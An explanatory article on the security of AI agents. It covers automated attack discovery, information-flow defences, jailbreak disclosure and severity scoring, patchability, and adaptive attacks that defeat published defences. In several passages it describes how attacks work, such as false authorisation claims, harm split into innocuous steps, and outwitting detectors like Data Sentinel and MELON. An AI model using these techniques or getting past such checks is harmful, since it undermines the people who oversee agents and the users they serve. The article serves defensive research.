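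Hand-written attacks are slow to produce and go out of date. As with GPTFuzzer's templates, an old attack can fail on a new version even if the weakness remains. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) address this by storing an explanation with each attack. Their system, AHA, uses AI agents to find weaknesses in other agents. It records each weakness as a "vulnerability concept", which includes the mechanism, the condition that makes it possible, an example, the resulting harm and the evidence that would refute the explanation.

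One concept is that an agent may accept a claim of ownership without proof when nothing else checks authorisation before a privileged action. Observing the agent verify ownership would count against this concept. AHA's tests confirmed it eight times and never refuted it.

AHA commits to a hypothesis before it designs the attack, so it can't invent an explanation afterwards to fit a lucky success. It then runs the attack in a fresh, isolated environment, and the benchmark's own judge decides whether harm occurred. Another agent reads the record of the run and decides whether it supports the hypothesis, refutes it or is inconclusive. AHA keeps a concept for later use if at least one confirmed test caused real harm, there are at least three confirmations, and

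(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations in four conclusive tests give 4/6, or 0.67, which is enough. Three in five give 4/7, or 0.57, which is not.

Mao and colleagues tested 18 settings, combining three benchmarks, three models and two programming agents, Claude Code and Codex. AHA found 117 concepts, which the researchers grouped into eight families. The largest family, false claims of authorisation, had 29 concepts and appeared in 15 of the 18 settings. The second largest, with 23 concepts, was harm split into steps that each look harmless. In one case, six routine edits to a configuration file together removed a security check.

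The team then froze the concepts and used them on cases AHA had not seen, with one attempt per case. The table shows the share of cases in which the attack succeeded, averaged over models and agents:

| Benchmark | How the attack arrives | AHA | Best earlier search method | Benchmark's own attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | In the user's messages | 76% | 60% | 60% |
| AgentDyn | In data the agent reads | 23% | 6% | 8% |
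| DTap | Both ways | 42% | 38% | 43% |
| All three | | 47.0% | 32.8% | 37.0% |

AutoRISE, the best earlier search method across all three benchmarks, scored 32.8% overall. Replaying the benchmarks' own attacks did better than any earlier search method, and slightly better than AHA on DTap, though these attacks had the advantage of being written for their particular cases. AHA's overall lead over this simple alternative is 10 points, compared with 14 over AutoRISE.

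AHA's lead also comes partly from stronger models. Its researcher agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while the earlier methods generated their attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max. When Mao and colleagues ran AHA on Qwen against one of the three target models, AHA tied with the best of four earlier methods on AgentHazard and led by one point on DTap. It kept a clear lead only on AgentDyn, at 34% against 23%. This comparison did not include AutoRISE.

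The better evidence for storing explanations comes from tests that removed parts of AHA. Without the refuting condition, success on unseen cases fell by 13 points on average. The concepts also led to repairs, such as checking authorisation before a privileged action. A set of these repairs reduced the attack success rate on AgentHazard by 41 points, although the attacks had not been designed to get around them. The results may not apply to Claude Code and Codex as most people use them, because the team ran both agents with Chinese models instead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

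### Treating the model as untrusted

Even if nobody can stop a model from confusing data with instructions, the software around it can limit the damage. David C describes the model as a confused deputy, a component that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. One simple rule is to reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to any tools the stranger isn't allowed to use. Filters and special training are weaker protection, because they still depend on a model to recognise an attack, and adaptive attacks have defeated many of them.

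More precise designs track where data came from and whether it may influence an action. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces this approach to information-flow control, an older branch of computer security. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that puts two labels on each piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. For instance, the decision to make a payment must come from trusted data, and a message may go only to people allowed to read its contents.

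Applied directly, these rules would cripple an assistant. Once the model has read a stranger's email, anything it writes afterwards might reflect that email, so the whole conversation becomes untrusted. FIDES therefore hides the email from the model that makes decisions. If the user asks it to summarise three emails and send the summary to Ann, it can proceed as follows:

1. The planning model calls the email tool. The software stores the untrusted text in variables and shows the model only their names.
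2. The planning model asks a second model to summarise the contents. The second model has no tools, and the software stores its summary in another variable.
3. The planning model calls the messaging tool with Ann as the recipient and the summary variable as the message.

The planning model never sees the emails' text, so that text cannot make it choose another recipient. An attacker can still spoil the summary, for example by getting the second model to leave it empty.

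Some tasks depend on the content of the emails, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if someone has asked for one. For these tasks, FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no before it reaches the planning model. An attacker could still make the answer wrong, but couldn't use a yes or no to pass the planning model a new instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks. With no defence, 152 injections succeeded. With FIDES and its label checks, none did. The cost was in the tasks completed when there was no attack:

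| Type of task | No defence | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% |

The average falls from 84% to 50%. According to the paper's summary, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but the basic agent is subject to the same checks. Part of the loss comes from GPT-4o's trouble using variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the travel score rose from 41% to 68%. Other losses are deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are designed to prevent.

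Costa and colleagues got the zero with labels that were right from the start, because they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. In a real product, someone has to choose the labels before knowing where attacks will come from. The version they tested also left out the restricted yes-or-no answers.

AgentDojo may also make such defences look more useful than they are. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn do, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. CaMeL, a design from Google and ETH Zurich, turns the user's request into a fixed program before reading any outside data. It stopped every attack in AgentDyn but completed none of the tasks. DRIFT, a more flexible design, completed 30% of them with GPT-4o, compared with 53% for the undefended model.

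Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, report a much smaller drop in completed tasks. Just before the agent calls a tool, PACE checks where the data came from and whether the user's request authorises the action. On eight benchmarks, the agent with PACE completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than the undefended agent. The team also searched for attacks designed against PACE in 30 cases. The search succeeded in 21 of them without the defence and in none with it, though with so few cases the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%.

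PACE reduced the share of tasks completed much more on a subset of AgentDyn, from 66.7% to 33.3%. With only the check on the data's origin, the agent completed no tasks in that subset. Nearly every useful action there depended on something the agent had read, so PACE had to use the user's authorisation to restore calls that the origin check would have blocked. The proof that untrusted data cannot reach an unsafe action covers a stricter version of PACE that never restores a blocked call, and the team did not test that version.

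## Reproducing, repairing and retesting a failure

When a C program crashes, a programmer can usually rerun the same input, find the line that fails, change it and check that the crash is gone. With a language model, even the first step is unreliable, because the same prompt may fail on one run and not on the next.

### A failure that happens 2% of the time

Chat services usually pick each token at random, giving likelier tokens a better chance, so a prompt might get 98 refusals and two harmful answers. If a failure has probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

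1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a prompt triggers a failure with probability p = 0.02 on each run, the chance of seeing the failure at least once in n = 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An engineer who runs the prompt 100 times therefore has a 13% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With only ten runs, that chance rises to 82%, and the engineer may well close a real report as impossible to reproduce.

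A useful report gives a count, such as 2 failures in 100 runs, along with the model version, the sampling settings and the model's complete input. That count is still a rough measurement, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Turning off random sampling makes runs easier to repeat, but the model then always picks the most likely token, and a rare failure usually depends on a less likely one.

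An attacker needs only one success and can automate the attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, working as a programming agent. Prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the formula would give 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rate after a hundred was only 63%, even though the attacker could adapt. This is probably because some targets failed almost at once and others hardly ever did. Similarly, an average failure rate of 2% could mean that every conversation has a small chance of failure, or that the model always fails in one situation out of fifty. The second case should be much easier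 to repair.

### Sorting failures that have no faulty line

Testers can group software crashes by the line of code at fault, but they can't group failing prompts this way. Grouping prompts by wording separates paraphrases of the same trick, and grouping them by topic puts unrelated tricks together. It is better to count two prompts as the same failure if one repair fixes both, which is close to how the CVE Program counts vulnerabilities, but testers can't do this until a repair exists.

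Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, suggest working on two levels, as software security does with CWE entries for types of weakness and CVE IDs for particular cases. Prompt injection already has a CWE entry, CWE-1427, and CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists 29 numbered vulnerabilities that refer to it. This arrangement works for flaws in a particular product, but it gives little help in deciding whether two prompts that fool the same model are one case or two.

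### Who accepts a report

OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE IDs to flaws in its own products, but not to jailbreaks, hallucinations or other model behaviour, which have separate reporting channels. It also generally assigns no ID to flaws on its own servers. A caching bug that corrupted other customers' answers would therefore probably get no ID if it occurred on OpenAI's servers, although the same kind of bug got one in vLLM.

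This fits NVIDIA's view that CVE IDs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". A failure that occurs 2% of the time and can be triggered by countless paraphrases is hardly discrete, so leaving it out of the catalogue is defensible as long as researchers can report it elsewhere.

Researchers who find a jailbreak often can't report it to the model's developer. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bug bounties that pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement that can bar them from discussing their findings indefinitely, even after a fix. It's also unclear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same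 weakness.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit without an agreement and publish later, once they have settled the timing with Anthropic, but the programme pays nothing. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

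Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements that expire once a flaw is fixed or after a set period, published rules for judging severity, and eventually an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, warn every affected company at once and set a deadline for publication. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Gleave isn't neutral, since he heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But the case for a shared channel seems strong, because a jailbreak that transfers between models can affect several companies at once, like a bug in a software library they all use.

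### How severe is a jailbreak?

A developer with many reports also has to decide which to deal with first. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* describes an early scoring system for jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing a broader one for AI systems.

In mid-2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It adds up scores for four properties:

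- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different targets or tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

If the jailbreak adds nothing to what existing tools can do, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Reviewers can raise a rating, for instance when no repair is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

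Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a Java logging library. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today it scores zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell, even though nobody has repaired the model's weakness. The scale measures added danger rather than the model's weakness, so it is useful for deciding what is urgent but would be a poor way to track whether a model's defences are improving.

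Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises another objection, that the score leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak matters far more in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a shop's chatbot. CVSS has the same weakness, and US federal agencies no longer use it to set their repair deadlines.

### Retrain, filter or edit

Retraining a model is far less precise than adding a length check to the C function. It can change answers that were already correct and still block only the attack wordings in the training data.

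A filter, usually a separate classifier that blocks suspicious requests or replies and leaves the model unchanged, is quicker to deploy. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it, reportedly because researchers at Amazon had got the model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic suspended access, trained a better classifier and announced the model's return on 30 June. According to Resilient Cyber, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a result that government testers checked.

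That repair is fast and effective for one technique, but the figure doesn't cover other routes to the same behaviour. Anthropic also deliberately set the filter to block some harmless requests. For example, when Resilient Cyber's author asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, the classifier passed him to an older model.

A targeted edit changes only the part of the system that causes the failure. This requires knowing where the fault is, so the best example comes from glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that a model never properly learned.

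### A local repair that works

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues published GlitchPatch, which repairs glitch tokens without changing the model's weights. They first tried the simpler approach of deleting the tokenizer's rule for building each glitch token, so that the model would receive smaller, familiar pieces. This worked badly because normal tokens can depend on the same rules. For example, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure", which the model handles well, from the glitch token "rastructure".

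Deleting the rules repaired 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B. It also broke 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal tokens. Since most tokens are normal, the share of the vocabulary that failed rose from 17.2% to 18.9% in Llama and from 11.9% to 12.7% in Qwen.

GlitchPatch lets the tokenizer finish and then replaces only the glitch tokens in its output with other tokens that spell the same text. Asked about "fortawesome", one model described a game about building forts. With the replacement, it described an icon library, as it did for "fort awesome". To choose among possible replacements, GlitchPatch runs 12 tests of repeating, spelling and counting, and computes

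U = fixed/12 − 2 × broken/passed − 0.02 × added/8

Here "fixed" is the number of failed tests that now succeed, "broken" is the number of successful tests that now fail, "passed" is the number of tests the original token passed, and "added" is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the original passed 4 tests. Replacement A fixes 7, breaks 1 and adds 2 tokens, so it scores 0.583 − 0.5 − 0.005, or about 0.08. Replacement B fixes 5, breaks none and adds 1 token, so it scores about 0.41. Further tests must confirm the higher-scoring replacement before it enters the table of replacements. The formula can't score a token that passed no tests, so GlitchPatch doesn't repair such tokens, although they would seem to need it most.

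Tang and colleagues compared it with three repairs that work inside the model, averaging over ten models:

| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations while the model runs | 24.6% |
| GlitchEdit | Rows of the embedding table | 58.4% |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small set of extra weights | 70.7% |
| GlitchPatch | Tokens in the input | 85.1% |

With GlitchPatch, the average share of failing tokens fell from 14.9% to 2.3%. No normal token got worse, because GlitchPatch never changes an input that contains no glitch token. Scores on general benchmarks stayed the same or rose by up to 0.025 percentage points, and requests took less than 0.1% longer on average.

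The improvement in practical use was smaller. On question-answering, copying and coding tasks that involved glitch tokens, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens had no replacement that spelled the same text. The table is specific to one version of one model, so the developer has to rebuild it after any retraining. Building it took up to about two hours on eight graphics processors.

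GlitchPatch avoids using the missing token instead of teaching it to the model. This is possible because glitch tokens have an exact test and most have a harmless substitute that spells the same text, whereas jailbreaks have neither.

### Are AI flaws unpatchable?

Sinha and colleagues argue that many of the best-known flaws in AI systems have no known fix, whereas a small code change often repairs an ordinary software flaw. Their main example is adversarial images, on which they see little progress after more than a decade of research.

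Sinha and colleagues also give two examples of unpatchable flaws in ordinary systems. Spectre is a family of attacks on processors that predict which instructions come next and start them early. A wrong prediction can leave traces of secret data, and preventing this completely would mean giving up much of the speed gained. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce which internet addresses they can reach, was designed without any check that an announcement is true, and too much of the internet depends on it to replace it. In both cases, engineers block known attacks where they can, make new ones harder and add layers of protection. The paper recommends the same for AI, and points out that AI systems are not yet locked into insecure designs.

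The examples are well chosen, but they weaken any suggestion that AI is unique in this respect. "Unpatchable" is also too strong for a single known attack, as the Fable 5 classifier shows, though it is much more convincing for whole classes of attack. People disagree about how much of a class a repair can cover. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class from a few examples.

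Resilient Cyber also cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. This rules out a perfect fixed defence, but developers update their defences, so it matters whether the updates ever catch up with new attacks.

### When repeated repair catches up

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, analyse this with what they call patch regions. A region is a family of attacks that a single repair can remove, such as every paraphrase of one trick. They prove that a defender eventually removes every attack if four conditions hold:

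1. The set of possible attacks is finite and doesn't grow.
2. In each round of testing, every region that still contains a working attack has at least some minimum chance of discovery.
3. Discovering one attack leads to a repair that removes its whole region.
4. Later updates never undo a repair.

If region i has a chance of discovery of at least ηᵢ in each round, the expected number of rounds is at most

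1/η₁ + 1/η₂ + … + 1/ηₘ

The size of the regions makes an enormous difference. Suppose there are 1,000 working attacks in 10 families of 100, and each round of testing hits one of the 1,000 at random. If each repair removes only the attack that the tester found, the expected time is

1000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000) ≈ 7,485 rounds

Most of this goes on the last few attacks, because when only one is left, it takes 1,000 rounds on average to hit it. If each repair removes a whole family, the time is

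10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29 rounds

Repairing one prompt at a time also succeeds in theory if the set of working attacks is finite. But there are about 10⁹⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, and if even a tiny fraction of them are working attacks, there are too many to repair this way in practice. If the set keeps growing, the defender may eventually stop any particular attack but never stop all of them at once.

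The proofs are sound, and Majumdar and Chavan checked the main ones by computer in Lean, but the proofs don't show whether real systems meet their conditions. The set of possible attacks normally grows, because each new tool or longer context allows new ones. For example, many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long conversation with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants, was impossible when models could read only short texts. Updates can also undo earlier repairs, because further training can weaken a model's refusals.

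The third condition is the most doubtful for models. Yu and colleagues revived the GPT-3.5 template with a little extra text, which is evidence against this condition. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) finds that models trained on examples of attacks remain brittle when those examples cover too few strategies. Majumdar and Chavan show that repairs can be imperfect, as long as each has some chance of fixing the whole region. But nobody seems to have measured how large the regions are for any real model. Measuring them would mean repairing one attack and then counting how many independently written attacks from the same family still work.

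A defender may not need to stop every attack. In the second half of their paper, Majumdar and Chavan model an attacker who stops searching when it no longer pays:

m × μ ≥ v × r / c

The left side contains the rate m at which the defender finds flaws first and the rate μ at which it repairs flaws that an attacker has already used. The right side contains the attacker's gain v per day of access, the productivity r of the search and the search's cost c. Under this model, a defender who repairs twice as fast needs to find flaws only half as fast.

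The cost of reliably jailbreaking a model varies widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated this cost for four models. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in its weakest area cost $24, while FAR.AI found no broadly effective attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000. Safeguards can therefore make an attack hundreds of times more expensive without making it impossible, but a well-funded group could easily pay $14,000.

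### The Attacker Moves Second

After a repair, the developer has to test again. If the original prompt failed 2% of the time, 149 clean runs in a row are enough to reduce the chance that an ineffective repair passes by luck to 5%. But these runs test only the original prompt, and an attacker who knows about the repair will write a new one.

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested how much this matters. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defences fall into four groups:

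- **Extra instructions.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a protective prompt that an optimiser has written.
- **Training on attacks.** Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injection.
- **Separate detectors.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor flag suspicious text.
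- **Hidden checks.** Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat and treats the input as an attack if the model fails to do so. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls.

Nasr and colleagues used four attacks, all of which followed the same loop of proposing an input, scoring the result and using the best attempts to write new ones. The first was the gradient search for suffixes, which they tried only on RPO and consider unreliable. In the second, a language model wrote attacks, saw the replies and scores, and learned which kinds worked through reinforcement learning. The third resembled GPTFuzzer, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rewriting the most promising attempts for up to 800 queries. The fourth was a contest with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

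Reinforcement learning got past RPO in 98% of cases, and past Circuit Breakers and StruQ in all of them. It also bypassed Data Sentinel every time, by redefining the task so that the secret word still came out correctly. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate, and the automated search raised it to 96%. For the other seven defences, the team ran the search on 80 cases from AgentDojo, the agent benchmark on which FIDES had stopped every attack:

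| Defence | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Search succeeds on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
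| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defence, yet the search succeeded in 75% of cases. A score of zero against old attacks was therefore almost no evidence that the model would resist new ones. The searches were also short: across all models and defences, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110.

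The defences did better in the last column than the paper's overall verdict suggests. Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini by about a third. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search budget would close this gap, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. PIGuard also halved the number of tasks that Gemini could complete, so part of its protection came with a loss of usefulness that few users would accept.

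The tests against MELON show most clearly how much an attacker gains from knowing about a defence. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model was not told about MELON. When the researchers told the attacking model how MELON works, it wrote text that behaved differently in the two runs that MELON compares, and the success rate rose to 95%.

On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program, so it overstates the human advantage. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

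Most human attempts failed. When MELON defended one version of Gemini, only 0.4% of submissions worked, compared with 11.1% without MELON. At that rate an attacker needs about 250 submissions for one success, and hundreds of contestants can easily produce that many, so the average success rate makes MELON look more secure than it is.

The team checked every successful attack by hand because automatic scores had misled them. In one case, the attacking model had learned to repeat a phrase so often that the target echoed it, which raised the score without showing any real weakness. They did not test CaMeL and similar designs, whose fixed plans would have blocked the attack in most of these scenarios. Their results are therefore strong evidence against defences that depend on a model's judgement, but provide none against those that restrict what the agent can do.

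### How defences have done since

Tests with fixed attacks are still misleading. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compares existing defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On average, the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the strongest adaptive attack.

An adaptive test can also mislead if the attack doesn't work. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist prompt injection, describes a test with an automatic attacker that learns from its successes. In most runs the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The researchers left out this result, which they could have presented as a perfect score, and wrote that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

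The newest models resist much better, but the improvement depends on the attacker. In November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues) tested seven models on 100 scenarios. The attackers were 16 copies of a model, working in teams that shared notes and could make 320 attempts in total. They tried to get the target to make a harmless but unrelated tool call, such as logging a health reading while it booked a tutor.

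Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios when smaller Gemini models attacked it with 150 attempts. When the attackers were copies of Argon, it resisted in 87 scenarios, and in 66 when they used all 320 attempts. No other model resisted in more than 10, and three leading open models resisted in one each. If Google had retested Argon with only its smaller models, it would have found no failures.

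The attackers also improved when they could reuse what had worked in earlier scenarios. Starting with no list of strategies, teams of Argon failed in 35 scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 5 when they could add each successful strategy to a shared list. A test that treats every scenario separately will therefore underestimate a persistent attacker. On the other hand, Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that surround Gemini in Google's products, and a model that makes an irrelevant tool call might still refuse a harmful one.

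Checks in ordinary code have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to keep a model from revealing secrets, using an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are unusually easy to filter, though, because the developer knows exactly what must not appear, and no such filter could recognise every piece of dangerous advice.

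Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which uses fixed rules to decide which tool calls an agent may make. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to get around Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They call this a single small result. The agent ran on a weak model with 7 billion parameters, they wrote the attack by hand from one template, and nobody had yet tried a gradient search against the same setup.
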